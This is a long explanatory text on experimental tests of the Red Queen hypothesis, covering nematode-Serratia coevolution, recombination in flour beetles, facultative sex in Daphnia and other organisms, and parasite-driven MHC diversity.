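Northern and southern dandelions differ in their enemies, but also in climate, soil and history. In a laboratory, researchers can start with copies of a single population, expose them to different parasites and follow how their reproduction evolves. They can also stop the parasites from evolving, which is not possible in the field.

### Why a test needs three treatments

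In one treatment, the hosts encounter no live parasites, which shows how laboratory conditions alone affect outcrossing. In another, each generation of hosts encounters the same parasite strain, which the researchers take from a frozen stock. In the last, the researchers collect parasites from hosts that have just died and use them to infect the next generation, so hosts and parasites can both evolve.

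The fixed-parasite treatment allows researchers to separate the effect of coevolution from that of infection itself. A parasite new to the population is a new hardship, and sex can speed up adaptation to a new hardship, as it did when Becks and Agrawal changed their rotifers' food and salinity. If this were the only benefit, outcrossing would rise with either live parasite and fall again once the hosts had adapted. The Red Queen hypothesis predicts that outcrossing will fall with the fixed parasite but stay high with the coevolving one, which keeps undoing the hosts' adaptation. The parasite-free treatment provides a baseline for judging whether the fixed parasite still favours outcrossing at the end of the experiment.

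### Worms and bacteria over 30 generations

Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011) used all three treatments in *Running with the Red Queen: Host-parasite coevolution selects for biparental sex*. The host was the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and the parasite was the bacterium *Serratia marcescens*, which can kill a worm within 24 hours of being eaten.

The researchers genetically altered some worm populations to reproduce only by selfing and others only by outcrossing. Wild-type populations could do both, and started with an outcrossing rate of about 20%. The team exposed five populations of each kind to a mutagen to add genetic variation, then put a copy of each population through every treatment, which made 45 populations in all.

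In each generation, the worms had to cross a layer of bacteria to reach their food, and the researchers moved the survivors' offspring to a fresh plate. In the coevolution treatment, they also transferred bacteria from worms that had died within 24 hours, which favored bacteria that killed quickly. This continued for 30 worm generations.

Outcrossing produces equal numbers of males and hermaphrodites, while selfing produces almost no males, so the share of males shows how much outcrossing has taken place. In the wild-type populations, outcrossing rose from 20% to over 70% within eight generations, whether or not the bacteria could evolve. It then stayed high until the end of the experiment in populations with coevolving bacteria, but fell steadily in those with the fixed strain until it was no higher than in worms without live parasites.

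All five selfing populations that faced coevolving bacteria died out within 20 generations. None of the other 40 populations did, including the selfing populations exposed to the fixed strain.

To find out why, the researchers exposed worms from before and after coevolution to different bacteria. In all three kinds of population, the coevolved bacteria killed more of the ancestral worms than the original strain did, so the bacteria had become more infectious. After ten generations, the selfing worms' current bacteria killed them at more than three times the rate at which the original strain had killed their ancestors. The selfing worms also died more often than their ancestors when both were exposed to the same coevolved bacteria. The bacteria may have adapted to those particular worms, but the selfing populations may also have accumulated harmful mutations as they shrank.

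Worms that could outcross kept pace with the evolving bacteria. After 30 generations, wild-type worms died from their current bacteria about as often as their ancestors had died from the original strain, although both species had changed. Worms that always outcrossed died less often than their ancestors had.

The extinctions show that outcrossing can save a population, but the populations that could only self-fertilize never competed with outcrossers. The Red Queen hypothesis also requires that outcrossers compete successfully with selfers in the same population.

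### Letting selfers invade

Slowinski, Morran and colleagues (2016), in *Coevolutionary interactions with parasites constrain the spread of self-fertilization*, tested this by adding a few worms that could self-fertilize to populations that could not. The residents carried two copies of an allele that stops hermaphrodites from making sperm, which makes them effectively female. The invaders carried the normal, dominant allele. Slowinski (2017), in *How Parasites Affect, and Are Affected by, Host Physiology*, reports that the team added about 38 invaders to 713 residents, so invaders began at about 5% of the population. Twelve starting populations went through each of the three treatments for 33 generations.

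The researchers estimated outcrossing by scoring the sex of about 200 worms from each population. If m is the proportion of males, the outcrossing rate is

2(m − 0.0015)

where 0.0015 allows for the rare males that selfing produces. If 71 of 200 worms are male, the estimate is about 71%. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points in either direction, so a single population's estimate is rough, but an average over 12 populations is much more reliable.

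Selfing spread fastest with heat-killed bacteria. With the fixed live strain, it stayed low for about ten generations and then increased rapidly. With coevolving bacteria, it remained rare, averaging about 5% at the end, roughly where it had started. Across 12 genotyped populations, differences in the frequency of worms with the normal allele accounted for 91% of the variation in selfing, so the coevolving bacteria had kept the selfing allele itself from spreading.

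The design helped the outcrossers because the team bred each group of invaders from a single hermaphrodite, which gave the invaders little genetic variety at first. This resembles one clone entering a varied sexual population, the situation in which parasites protect sex best. The invaders could gain variety by mating with resident males, but a more diverse group of selfers might have spread further.

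The bacteria in both experiments were also highly virulent, killing about 90% of worms that had not adapted to them. In *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023) repeated the invasion with four strains of *Serratia* of differing virulence. They added about 50 worms that could self-fertilize to about 950 that could only outcross, and ran the experiment for 24 generations.

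| Strain and initial virulence | Heat-killed bacteria | Fixed live bacteria | Coevolving bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Db11, low | Selfing spread | Selfing spread | Selfing spread |
| Sm933, intermediate | Selfing spread | Selfing spread | Selfing spread |
| SmD1, high | Selfing spread | Selfing spread after a delay | Selfing stayed rare |
| Sm2170, high | Selfing spread | Selfing spread after a delay | Selfing stayed rare |

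Only parasite strains that were both coevolving and highly virulent kept selfing rare. This agrees with the theoretical result that mild parasites cannot offset a large cost of sex.

However, the strains became more alike during the experiment. By generation 22, the intermediate strain and the two most virulent strains no longer differed significantly in how many worms they killed, yet selfing was still rare only in worms exposed to the two most virulent. The early difference may have determined the outcome, or a difference may have remained that the test was too small to detect. The researchers tested each worm population against its own current bacteria, so deaths could have declined because the worms became more resistant or because the bacteria became milder. The strains may also differ in other ways, such as how quickly they evolve. With only two strains on each side, it is hard to be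 certain that virulence made the difference.

### How parasites favour outcrossing

To test whether worms simply mate more often when parasites are around, Slowinski exposed young worms to *Serratia* for about two hours, paired each hermaphrodite with one male on a parasite-free plate, and counted the males among their offspring. Exposed worms outcrossed no more than unexposed ones. Two hours may have been too short to change their behaviour, although in another study less than six hours was enough to activate genes for immune defence.

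Hermaphrodites might also evolve a stronger tendency to mate. Slowinski took worms from populations that had spent 24 generations with heat-killed, fixed or coevolving bacteria and gave them all the same opportunity to outcross. The three groups did not differ in how much they outcrossed. Selection may have favoured a stronger tendency to mate, but the worms may have lacked the genetic variation to evolve one.

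Slowinski favours the explanation that coevolving bacteria kill a larger share of selfed worms than of outcrossed ones. Suppose that outcrossing produced 20 of 100 worms, half of them male, and selfing produced the other 80, all hermaphrodites. If the bacteria kill 30% of the outcrossed worms and 80% of the selfed ones, 7 males and 23 hermaphrodites survive. Males now make up 23% of the adults instead of 10%, so more hermaphrodites can find a mate, and outcrossing rises even if no worm's behaviour has changed. Slowinski had not yet tested whether selfed worms die more often.

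If the bacteria favour outcrossing because it produces varied offspring, they should not favour it where there is no genetic variation to reshuffle. Parrish, Penley and Morran (2016), in *The Integral Role of Genetic Variation in the Evolution of Outcrossing*, tested this using a population descended from crosses among 16 wild strains. They inbred two lines from it for eight generations until the worms in each were nearly identical, then treated part of each line with a mutagen to restore some variation. With the original population, this gave five kinds of worm. They divided each kind into ten populations of 1,000 and exposed half of these populations to live *Serratia* and half to heat-killed bacteria for eight generations.

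In all three kinds of genetically variable populations, outcrossing was higher with live bacteria than with dead ones, and the worms adapted to the parasite. In the two inbred lines, live bacteria reduced outcrossing for at least part of the experiment, and the worms did not adapt. *Serratia* therefore probably does not raise outcrossing just by killing more hermaphrodites than males, since this should have raised outcrossing in the inbred lines too.

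Outcrossing might still have helped by avoiding the harm of inbreeding, so Parrish and colleagues compared the fitness of selfed and outcrossed offspring at the start. Selfed offspring were significantly less fit in only one of the three varied lines, so inbreeding does not explain the result in the other two. Males may also have contributed in another way. *Reproductive system, temperature, and genetic background effects in experimentally evolving populations* points out that outcrossing can speed up adaptation if the best-adapted males father the most offspring.

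### Coevolution or just change?

The advantage of outcrossing lasted only when the bacteria kept evolving, but this does not prove that they were selecting against common genotypes. Slowinski and colleagues acknowledge that the kind of selection in their 2023 experiment remains unclear, and say that their results support the hypothesis but do not test it comprehensively.

Teotónio and colleagues suggest that, in an arms race, outcrossing could have helped the worms by reducing Hill–Robertson interference. The 2011 results show signs of an arms race, because the coevolved bacteria had become better at killing the ancestral worms. If the bacteria had only been following changes in the common genotypes, they might have lost some of their ability to kill the old ones. However, the original strain had not been through the same selection to kill worms, so some early improvement would be expected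 even if the two species later began to cycle. Other evidence that *Serratia* targets common genotypes is weak, since rarity protected worms only slightly in Gibson, White and colleagues' experiment.

*Turnover in local parasite populations temporarily favors host outcrossing over self‐fertilization* describes an experiment in which the parasite changed without coevolving. The worms had spent 30 generations adapting to one *Serratia* strain. The researchers set the initial outcrossing rate at about 50%, then exposed copies of the population to either the familiar strain or one of three new strains derived from it, for 18 generations. Worms exposed to a new strain outcrossed more than those exposed to the familiar one. But outcrossing declined over time with two of the new strains, and even the most virulent one increased it for only about 12 generations.

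A single change of parasite therefore gives outcrossing a temporary advantage. Repeated changes might maintain that advantage, for instance if virulent new strains arrived from elsewhere often enough. Outcrossing would then persist even if the parasites did not adapt to the local hosts, whereas the Red Queen hypothesis attributes its persistence to coevolution between the two.

Researchers could test this by exposing some worms to bacteria that were coevolving with a different worm population. These bacteria would keep changing, but not in response to the common genotypes of the worms exposed to them. If outcrossing stayed equally high, change in the bacteria would be enough to explain it, whereas a fall would suggest that the bacteria's adaptation to their own hosts mattered. Tracking the genotypes in each population would also show whether common ones declined and later recovered.

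*A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model* describes arms races and fluctuating selection as two ends of a continuum. It cites studies in which both occurred together, and one in which the kind of coevolution varied among replicate populations in the same experiment.

*Dynamism under the hood* (Graham and Chang van Oordt, 2026) describes recent experiments in which Belyi and colleagues found that the fitness of hosts and parasites depended on which genotypes met. If no genotype is best against every opponent, none should dominate permanently, and coevolution could maintain variety in both species. The Red Queen hypothesis requires this kind of dependence, though it could benefit varied clones as well as sexual populations.

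### When coevolution reduced the number of males

Coevolution with another bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, had the opposite effect on males. Masri, Schulte and colleagues (2013) describe two experiments with *C. elegans* in *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing*. One had 20 populations in each treatment and lasted 48 generations, and the other had 10 and lasted 28. In both, males became rarer in the coevolving populations than in those without the parasite, and settled at 10% to 20% of the worms.

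By the usual formula, that is still an outcrossing rate of about 20% to 40%, at least as high as the wild-type worms' starting rate in the 2011 experiment. The researchers added some males to prevent the loss of genetic variation, but only 1.25% of the population per generation on average. In earlier experiments, males added at a similar rate had stayed below 3% of the population, so something else was probably helping them persist.

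Masri and colleagues then looked for the causes. Males exposed to the bacterium survived less well than hermaphrodites and carried heavier infections. They also courted and mated less, and fewer of their group's offspring were male. In mixed groups, almost all the males moved away from the bacteria, a significantly higher proportion than among the hermaphrodites. This could have reduced mating further.

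Nevertheless, the grandoffspring of outcrossed worms survived the bacterium better than those of selfed worms in two independent tests. The researchers included a generation of selfing in between to remove any direct effects of mating on the mother. Parasites could thus select against males directly while favouring outcrossing, which requires males.

Outcrossing increased average survival but did not make survival significantly more variable, so this benefit was not clearly the one that the Red Queen hypothesis predicts. Masri and colleagues suggest heterozygote advantage as one possible cause. A clone could keep that advantage without producing males.

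The parasite and the experimental conditions are more likely causes of the decline in males than low genetic variation. The first experiment used worms from only three wild strains, but the second used a population from 16 strains, prepared in the same laboratory as the population in which Parrish and colleagues saw outcrossing rise with *Serratia*. Fleeing was useful in the *Serratia* experiments because worms that escaped the bacteria reached food and could breed there. In the *Bacillus* experiments, the worms lived in closed plastic balls designed to prevent escape, and males that moved away may only have missed chances to mate. Masri and colleagues also cite a study in which males resisted a fungus better than hermaphrodites did, so males are not weaker against every parasite.

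The *Bacillus* experiments had no treatment with a live parasite that was kept from evolving, so it is unclear whether males declined because the bacteria evolved or would have declined with any strain that harmed males more than it harmed hermaphrodites.

### From selfing to cloning

None of the nematode experiments included a clone, and selfing affects offspring differently from cloning. Each generation of selfing halves the share of genes at which a worm has two different alleles, leaving about 0.1% of the original share after ten generations. Selfing worms can therefore suffer more from harmful recessive alleles and lose any resistance that depends on having two different alleles, while a clone avoids both problems.

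A clone might therefore have lasted longer than the selfing worms that died out in the 2011 experiment. It could also have done worse, because selfing still reshuffles a worm's remaining variation, while a clone depends entirely on new mutations. The nematode results are good evidence that coevolving parasites can favour outcrossing over selfing, but only indirect evidence that they can protect sexual populations from clones.

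The water flea *Daphnia magna* allows a closer comparison because it produces both clonal and sexual offspring. Auld and colleagues compared the two in 2016. However, even a large difference in infection in one generation would not show whether sex persists, because parasites might adapt to the sexual offspring's genotypes in the next few generations, or other clones might escape infection and spread. A test comparable to the nematode invasions would have to follow sexual and clonal animals together for many generations, with no parasite, with a parasite prevented from evolving, and with a coevolving parasite.

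### Recombination in flour beetles

Coevolution could also change how much sexual animals reshuffle their genes. The red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, always outcrosses, so it can't be used to test whether parasites stop clones from replacing sexual animals, but its recombination rate can evolve. In *Antagonistic experimental coevolution with a parasite increases host recombination frequency*, Kerstes, Bérénos and colleagues (2012) divided each of eight beetle lines in two and let only one half coevolve with *Nosema whitei*, a single-celled parasite that must kill its host to spread. After 11 generations, they measured recombination in males from four of the lines, using genetic markers at the ends of ten stretches of DNA.

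Recombination was higher in the coevolved beetles, but only across short stretches. The researchers argue that an increase across the whole genome could produce this pattern, because the observed recombination rate between two markers cannot exceed 50%. The formula they used, known as Kosambi's map function, gives the observed rate as

r = ½ tanh(2d)

where d is the average number of crossovers between the markers on a chromosome passed to offspring. If d doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the observed rate nearly doubles, from 5.0% to 9.9%. If d doubles from 0.5 to 1, the rate only rises from 38% to 48%, which is much harder to detect. The argument is reasonable, but it means that the evidence for an increase across the genome comes mostly from the short stretches.

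Earlier results with these beetles conflict. According to Kerstes and colleagues, one study by their group found a change in recombination consistent with the Red Queen hypothesis, but a follow-up did not confirm it. Based on unpublished checks, they suspect that the beetles in the follow-up had too little genetic variation to respond. Teotónio and colleagues report that in an experiment where a nematode coevolved with a pathogen, recombination appeared to increase in the pathogen but not in the host.

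The 2012 experiment also lacked a treatment with parasites that did not evolve. The earlier study had included one, and after 12 generations recombination in that treatment was no different from that in the controls. Selection for insecticide resistance had not raised recombination either, so adapting to a new threat does not seem to be enough by itself to increase it.

Coevolved beetles kept more genetic diversity than the controls, and deaths from the parasite fluctuated in the early generations, as the Red Queen hypothesis predicts. But the beetles also became more resistant overall, and the parasite became less infectious. Kerstes and colleagues think that the parasite, which reproduces asexually and received no migrants, may have run out of genetic variation before the beetles did. If so, the advantage of extra recombination might have disappeared had the experiment continued. They interpret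 the increase in recombination as an evolved change, partly because they had found no sign in a follow-up study that infection itself makes a beetle recombine more.

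## Sex triggered by stress or infection

In the nematode and beetle experiments, reproduction changed because populations evolved over many generations. An individual can also change how it reproduces within its own lifetime. Facultative sex is the ability of an individual or lineage to reproduce with or without sex. If sex protects offspring from parasites, organisms with this ability should benefit most from sex when they are infected or likely to become infected.

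### The low price of occasional sex

Water fleas (*Daphnia*) produce clonal daughters while conditions are good. When conditions worsen, females clonally produce sons and then make eggs that need fertilising. According to *Daphnia as a versatile model system in ecology and evolution*, the fertilised eggs begin to develop, then stop and lie dormant in a protective case.

Aphids typically reproduce clonally in spring and summer. Shorter autumn days trigger the birth of males and egg-laying females, whose fertilised eggs survive the winter. Baker's yeast multiplies by budding while it has food. When a cell with two sets of chromosomes starves, it can form four spores with one set each, and these can later fuse with partners.

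Suppose sex halves a lineage's growth in any generation when it occurs. Over 20 generations, a lineage that has sex once falls behind a clone by a factor of two, or about 3.4% per generation, while one that has sex every generation falls behind by a factor of about a million. The yeast and algae experiments suggested that occasional sex may still provide much of the benefit.

A theory of why sex persists in aphids therefore does not necessarily explain why most mammals and birds reproduce only sexually. Parasites could explain this only if they made sex advantageous in nearly every generation, perhaps by reversing every few generations which gene combinations are beneficial. *Sexual selection and the evolution of obligatory sex* (Hadany and Beker, 2007) proposes an explanation that does not require parasites. In its model, obligate sex could evolve and persist in competition with facultative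 sex if individuals competed for mates.

### Why a parent in poor condition gains more from sex

The theorists Lilach Hadany and Sarah Otto argued that organisms should have sex more often when they are in poor condition, because they have less to lose by breaking up their genotypes. A parent that is doing well can pass on its successful genotype by copying itself.

In a simple model, organisms have one copy of each gene. Half have a good allele, G, and half have a bad one, B. All offspring with G survive, but only half of those with B do. Another allele, inherited independently, determines when its carriers mate. We can tell whether this allele spreads by following only the offspring that inherit it, ignoring the costs of sex for now.

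If a B parent copies itself, all its offspring have B and 50% survive. If it mates with a random partner, half of its offspring inherit the partner's version of the gene, which is G half of the time, so a quarter of them have G.

| Parent | Survival of offspring if it copies itself | Survival if it mates |
|---|---|---|
| G | 100% | 87.5% |
| B | 50% | 62.5% |

An allele that causes all its carriers to mate gains as much from B parents as it loses from G parents, so average survival is 75%, the same as without sex. An allele that causes only B parents to mate raises the average to 81.25%, so it spreads. The gain is greater when B is worse. If only 10% of B offspring survived, mating would raise a B parent's success from 10% to 32.5%, which would be worthwhile even if mating halved the number of offspring.

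The example assumes that partners are a random sample of the population. If only B parents mated, they would mate only with each other and gain nothing. The problem is smaller when many genes are involved, because two parents can be in poor condition for different genetic reasons. The argument also requires condition to depend on genotype. A parent gains nothing by changing its offspring's genes in a famine that hurts every genotype equally, but an infection may mean that local parasites match the parent's genotype.

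The argument is weaker in organisms with two copies of each gene, especially for recombination. Suppose a female has G on one chromosome and B on the other chromosome of the pair. The allele that controls recombination is as likely to be on the chromosome with G as on the one with B, and her poor condition does not show which. Extra recombination therefore moves the allele away from G as often as from B. Mating with another individual can still help, because half of each offspring's genes come from the mate.

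In *Selection for Plastic, Pathogen-Inducible Recombination in a Red Queen Model*, Rybnikov, Frenkel and colleagues (2021) simulated coevolving hosts and parasites that had two copies of each gene and always reproduced sexually. They compared hosts that recombined at the best fixed rate with hosts that recombined more when infected, or when the parasites that could infect them were more common. They placed the allele controlling recombination away from the genes for infection to exclude what they call the "abandon-ship" mechanism, in which an allele benefits by leaving a bad combination.

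The flexible strategies won in only about 9% to 11% of the conditions that produced regular cycles and favoured some recombination, rising to about 20% when parasites had to infect a host to survive. These percentages depend on the range of conditions that Rybnikov and colleagues chose, so they do not show how often such a response should evolve in nature. But selection favoured responding to the risk of infection more often than responding to infection itself. The most successful change in the recombination rate was only a quarter of a percentage point in either direction.

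### Immediate responses and evolved changes

If organisms reproduce sexually more often soon after exposure to parasites, that does not show that parasites caused this response to evolve. A population can also evolve more sex without any individual responding to infection. In Slowinski's nematodes, for example, coevolving bacteria favoured outcrossing, but brief exposure did not make individual worms outcross more.

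To measure evolved change, researchers first have to remove the parasite. In *Coevolving parasites and population size shape the evolution of mating behaviour*, Kerstes, Bérénos and Martin (2013) took flour beetles from populations that had coevolved with a parasite for 24 generations and bred them without it for two more. They expected both sexes to have become more eager to mate, since more partners would make offspring more varied. Instead, males from large coevolved populations mounted females less often than males from large control populations did. Females from coevolved populations received fewer mounts but mated about as often as control females, which may mean they had become more willing.

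### More mates for exposed snails

Sexual mud snails cannot switch to cloning, but a female can have more varied young by mating with several males. For *Exposure to parasites increases promiscuity in a freshwater snail* (2014), Soper, King and colleagues marked each snail with nail polish to identify it and put 17 males and 17 females in each of 24 containers. They then added duck droppings that contained both worm eggs and bacteria, only worm eggs, only bacteria, or neither.

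Over the next ten days, the snails formed more mating pairs in both treatments with worm eggs than in the sterile one, while bacteria alone had no significant effect. Females also had more partners in both treatments with worm eggs, but males had significantly more only when the droppings also contained bacteria. The snails responded within a day or so, long before the worms could have matured inside them, so exposure was enough to trigger the extra mating.

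The researchers did not test whether the exposed snails' young were more varied or more resistant. A snail that may soon be sterile could also benefit from breeding quickly, whatever the genotypes of its young. Having more partners could then be a by-product of mating more often.

### Recombinant offspring after infection

Fruit flies, too, reproduce only sexually, but the share of their offspring that inherit recombined chromosomes can change. In *Fruit flies diversify their offspring when sick*, Singh and Schlenke describe experiments they published with colleagues in 2015. Females infected with either of two distantly related bacteria had a higher share of recombinant offspring, but females with sterile wounds or injections of dead bacteria did not. Parasitic wasps had the same effect when they attacked larvae, which do not yet produce eggs, so some signal of the attack must have lasted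 into adulthood.

More frequent recombination did not fully explain the change. When a female fly makes an egg, only one of four sets of chromosomes ends up in it. In infected flies, recombined chromosomes seemed to reach the next generation more often than chance would predict. National Geographic reported that the team had measured only one small part of the genome and had not shown that the offspring resisted parasites better.

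Later experiments tested other infections in *Drosophila* flies. *Wolbachia Infection Associated with Increased Recombination in Drosophila* linked *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that mothers pass to their young, to more recombination in one of the two parts of the genome tested. *The Intracellular Symbiont Wolbachia pipientis Enhances Recombination in a Dose-Dependent Manner* also found an increase with *Wolbachia*, but not with another bacterium, *Spiroplasma*.

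The *Wolbachia* results are hard to explain as a defence, because the infected flies in the first study had more offspring than uninfected ones. Recombination also rises in flies after starvation and heat shock, according to *Diet-induced changes in titer support a discrete response of Wolbachia-associated plastic recombination*. Some of these increases may be side effects of stress or of changes inside the cell.

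Results from other animals are mixed. Yellow fever mosquitoes recombined more when infected with a single-celled parasite, according to *The effect of parasite infection on the recombination rate of the mosquito*. But the paper also cites a study of house mice in which bacterial infection did not raise recombination.

The mosquito paper cites increased recombination in the leaves of thale cress and tobacco after infection by a mildew-causing organism. Changes in a leaf do not normally reach the seeds, so they would not make offspring more varied. Rybnikov and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Kathiria and others in which the offspring of virus-infected tobacco plants recombined more and were more resistant to viruses, bacteria and fungi. But protection against such different attackers looks more like generally stronger defences than escape from one parasite strain. Rybnikov and colleagues also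 cite work on thale cress as an exception to the usual increase in recombination.

### An alga that changes form

The marine alga *Emiliania huxleyi* has two forms that can each multiply without sex. Cells with two sets of chromosomes usually have chalky plates and form vast blooms, which viruses often destroy. Cells with one set have two whip-like tails and thin scales, and the viruses do not destroy them. In *The “Cheshire Cat” escape strategy of the coccolithophore Emiliania huxleyi* (2008), Frada, Probert and colleagues proposed that infected populations escape by producing cells with one set. This would require meiosis, the cell division that halves the number of chromosome sets and is a normal part of sex.

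Frada, Rosenwasser and colleagues (2017), in *Morphological switch to a resistant subpopulation in response to viral infection*, tested this by infecting two strains with a virus. Nearly all the cells died. In the strain with chalky plates, swimming cells with scales appeared after seven days and grew despite the virus. These cells still had two sets of chromosomes, and genes used in meiosis had not become consistently more active, so the cells had apparently taken on the resistant form without meiosis. They grew about 15% more slowly than the original strain when no virus was present.

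Even the 2008 version differs from the Red Queen hypothesis, because a cell's protection would come from its form rather than from a rare genotype. The protection may also be incomplete, since Mordecai, Verret and colleagues (2017), in *Schrödinger's Cheshire Cat*, found viral RNA in a culture of cells with one set of chromosomes that showed no sign of dying.

### Water fleas during epidemics

Water fleas can switch between cloning and sex, so they come closest to the case the theory describes. Gowler, Rogalski and colleagues (2021), in *Density, parasitism, and sexual reproduction are strongly correlated in lake Daphnia populations*, followed water flea populations in 15 Michigan lakes for three years. Some populations shifted almost entirely to sex in autumn, and others stayed clonal throughout.

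Sex was more common where more animals were infected (a correlation of 0.35) and where there were more parasite species (0.60). But it was also more common in denser populations (0.64), and crowding triggers sex in water fleas even without parasites. The published correlations imply that, after allowing for density, the correlation between infection and sex falls to about 0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in 45 yearly records. The correlation between the number of parasite species and sex falls to about 0.21. Density and the number of parasite species were so closely correlated that the survey cannot separate their effects.

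Gowler and colleagues also cite experiments in which more susceptible genotypes were more likely to switch to sex. This fits the theory better than a correlation across lakes does, because it compares genotypes. However, *Pasteuria* sterilises the water fleas it infects, so a female would have to respond to the risk before an infection is established.

### Diversification or escape?

In water fleas, aphids and yeast, sex also produces eggs or spores that survive bad conditions. *The limits of stress-tolerance for zooplankton resting stages in freshwater ponds* notes that wind and birds can carry the dormant eggs of water fleas to new places. Stress might therefore trigger sex because dormancy lets offspring avoid the danger, even if reshuffling their genes has no benefit. This would explain why water fleas also reproduce sexually in response to food shortage, shorter days and, as *Mating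 Behavior of Daphnia* describes, chemicals released by predators.

The benefit of escaping parasites through dormancy can be mistaken for a benefit of genetic diversity. In the earlier matching-alleles example, genotype A had a fitness of 0.60 in generation 8 and 0.97 in generation 18. An egg of this genotype that lay dormant for those ten generations would avoid most of its parasites without any genetic change. Dormancy can also be a defence by itself. According to *The consequences of viral infection on protists*, a virus causes the diatom *Chaetoceros socialis*, a microscopic alga, to form thick-walled spores, which do not produce infectious virus.

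*The timings of host diapause and epidemic progression mediate host genetic diversity* (Auld, Brand and Bussière, 2023) compared the effects of dormancy and sex in 20 outdoor tanks. The researchers stocked each tank with the same 12 genotypes of *Daphnia magna* and the same mixture of *Pasteuria*, then followed 80 epidemics over four years. Populations that produced dormant eggs early relative to the epidemic were more genetically diverse the next year and had smaller epidemics. A statistical model based on this timing explained the later diversity better than models that included the total amount of sex. Early eggs probably preserved alleles that parasites would otherwise have removed.

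This is good evidence for escape in time but weak evidence against a benefit from reshuffling. The researchers measured diversity as expected heterozygosity, which depends only on how common each allele is. Reshuffling does not change allele frequencies, so this measure could not detect reshuffling's main effect. According to work that Gowler and colleagues cite, sexual offspring of water fleas resist current parasites better than clonal offspring, which suggests that dormancy is not the only benefit of sex.

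Dormancy cannot explain the responses of snails and flies, because their sexual offspring do not lie dormant. But those animals always reproduce sexually, so their responses do not show that infection makes sex preferable to cloning. A few lines of *Daphnia* can make dormant eggs without sex, which would allow a more direct test. Researchers could store sexual and clonal dormant eggs for the same time, hatch them together and expose the young to parasites from before and after the dormant period. If both kinds did equally well, and better against the later parasites than the earlier ones, escape in time would be enough to explain the benefit. If the sexual young did better than the clonal young against parasites from both periods, reshuffling genes would probably have helped too.

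## Parasites and the diversity of immune genes

Mammals and birds cannot switch between cloning and sex as water fleas do, so biologists cannot test whether infection makes them switch. Instead, biologists have looked for signs of coevolution in vertebrate immune genes. The genes of the major histocompatibility complex (MHC) are the most variable known in vertebrates. One possible reason is that parasites adapt to common MHC alleles.

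### How MHC molecules display an invader

Cells cut proteins into short fragments. An MHC molecule holds one fragment in a groove and displays it on the cell's surface, where immune cells called T cells can recognise it. Class I molecules display fragments of proteins made inside the cell, including viral proteins, and killer T cells destroy cells that display foreign fragments. Class II molecules display fragments of material that immune cells have taken in from outside. Helper T cells recognise these and coordinate the immune response.

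Each allele produces a groove that fits only some fragments. In humans, class I molecules in the B7 group hold fragments whose second amino acid is proline, while those in the B27 group hold fragments with one of three positively charged amino acids in that position. The last amino acid usually matters too. A protein 500 amino acids long contains 492 overlapping fragments that are nine amino acids long. If an allele requires one particular amino acid in the second position and any of five in the last, and all 20 amino acids are equally common, only about six of the 492 fragments will fit.

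A mutation that replaces the proline can therefore stop B7 molecules from binding a viral fragment. The virus gains no such benefit from the mutation in a host whose MHC molecules display other fragments.

Displaying more fragments can have drawbacks. Cherry (2026) explains in *Heterozygote advantage cannot explain MHC diversity* that MHC molecules also display fragments of the body's own proteins. The body eliminates T cells that react to these fragments, so a wider display may leave fewer T cells to recognise invaders. It may also increase the risk of autoimmune disease.

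Human MHC genes are known as HLA genes. The IPD-IMGT/HLA Database's *Statistics* listed 43,758 HLA alleles in early 2026, including 9,022 of the gene HLA-A, 10,876 of HLA-B and 9,031 of HLA-C. The database opened in 1998 with 964 alleles, according to its *Database Growth* page. Some alleles differ only in ways that do not change the protein, so the 10,876 HLA-B alleles produce only 6,451 different proteins. The totals include rare alleles from around the world. Among 996 men in Chicago, researchers found 41 alleles of HLA-A and 85 of HLA-B, enough HLA-B alleles to form 3,655 different pairs.

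### Three ways parasites could maintain the diversity

Heterozygote advantage is one possible explanation for the diversity of MHC genes. An individual with two different alleles of an MHC gene can display more kinds of protein fragments than one with two copies of the same allele. *The importance of immune gene variability (MHC) in evolutionary ecology and conservation* distinguishes true heterozygote advantage from cases where a heterozygote merely does as well as the better homozygote.

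Comparing all heterozygotes with all homozygotes can obscure this difference. Suppose that a single copy of allele A gives full protection, allele B gives none, and A makes up 20% of the alleles. With random mating, 4% of individuals are AA, 32% are AB and 64% are BB. All the heterozygotes are protected, compared with only 6% of the homozygotes. But AB individuals are no fitter than AA individuals, so A will eventually replace B and the diversity will disappear.

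Parasites could also maintain diversity through negative frequency-dependent selection, by adapting to common MHC alleles. *Role of MHC-Linked Susceptibility Genes* contrasts the stable mixture of alleles expected under heterozygote advantage with the continually changing mixture expected under frequency dependence. In the simulations in *MHC allele frequency distributions under parasite-driven selection*, frequency dependence better preserved new alleles, while heterozygote advantage better preserved existing ones. With heterozygote advantage alone, no allele increased sharply.

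Finally, different parasites may prevail at different times and places. An allele should then do well wherever it protects against the local parasites, even if it is common there. *Divergent selection on locally adapted major histocompatibility complex immune genes experimentally proven* (Eizaguirre, Lenz and colleagues, 2012) tested this with second-generation hybrids between lake and river sticklebacks, kept in field enclosures. MHC genotypes were adapted to the parasites of the habitat they came from, independently of the fish's other genes.

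These mechanisms can operate together, and field data rarely separate them. With random mating, an allele with a frequency of 1% has 99% of its copies in heterozygotes, compared with 70% for an allele with a frequency of 30%. If carriers of rare alleles are healthier, the reason could therefore be either rarity or heterozygosity. A single survey may also miss an advantage of rarity, because parasites adapt after a delay.

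### Can heterozygote advantage work alone?

De Boer, Borghans and colleagues (2004), in *Heterozygote advantage fails to explain the high degree of polymorphism*, modelled hosts whose fitness depended on the particular MHC alleles they carried. Earlier models had often given all heterozygotes the same fitness, which allowed poor alleles to persist. In the new model, an allele could persist among n alleles only if

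f > H(n − 1)/n

where f is the allele's contribution to fitness and H is the harmonic mean of all n contributions. With ten alleles, each contribution must be more than 90% of the mean. With 50, it must be more than 98%. De Boer and colleagues considered such similar contributions unrealistic.

Members of the same team also simulated pathogens that evolved along with their hosts. Heterozygote advantage could not explain the observed diversity even in very large populations, but coevolution could maintain more than 50 alleles of a gene. The pathogens mainly evolved to avoid display by the most common alleles, and allele frequencies kept changing.

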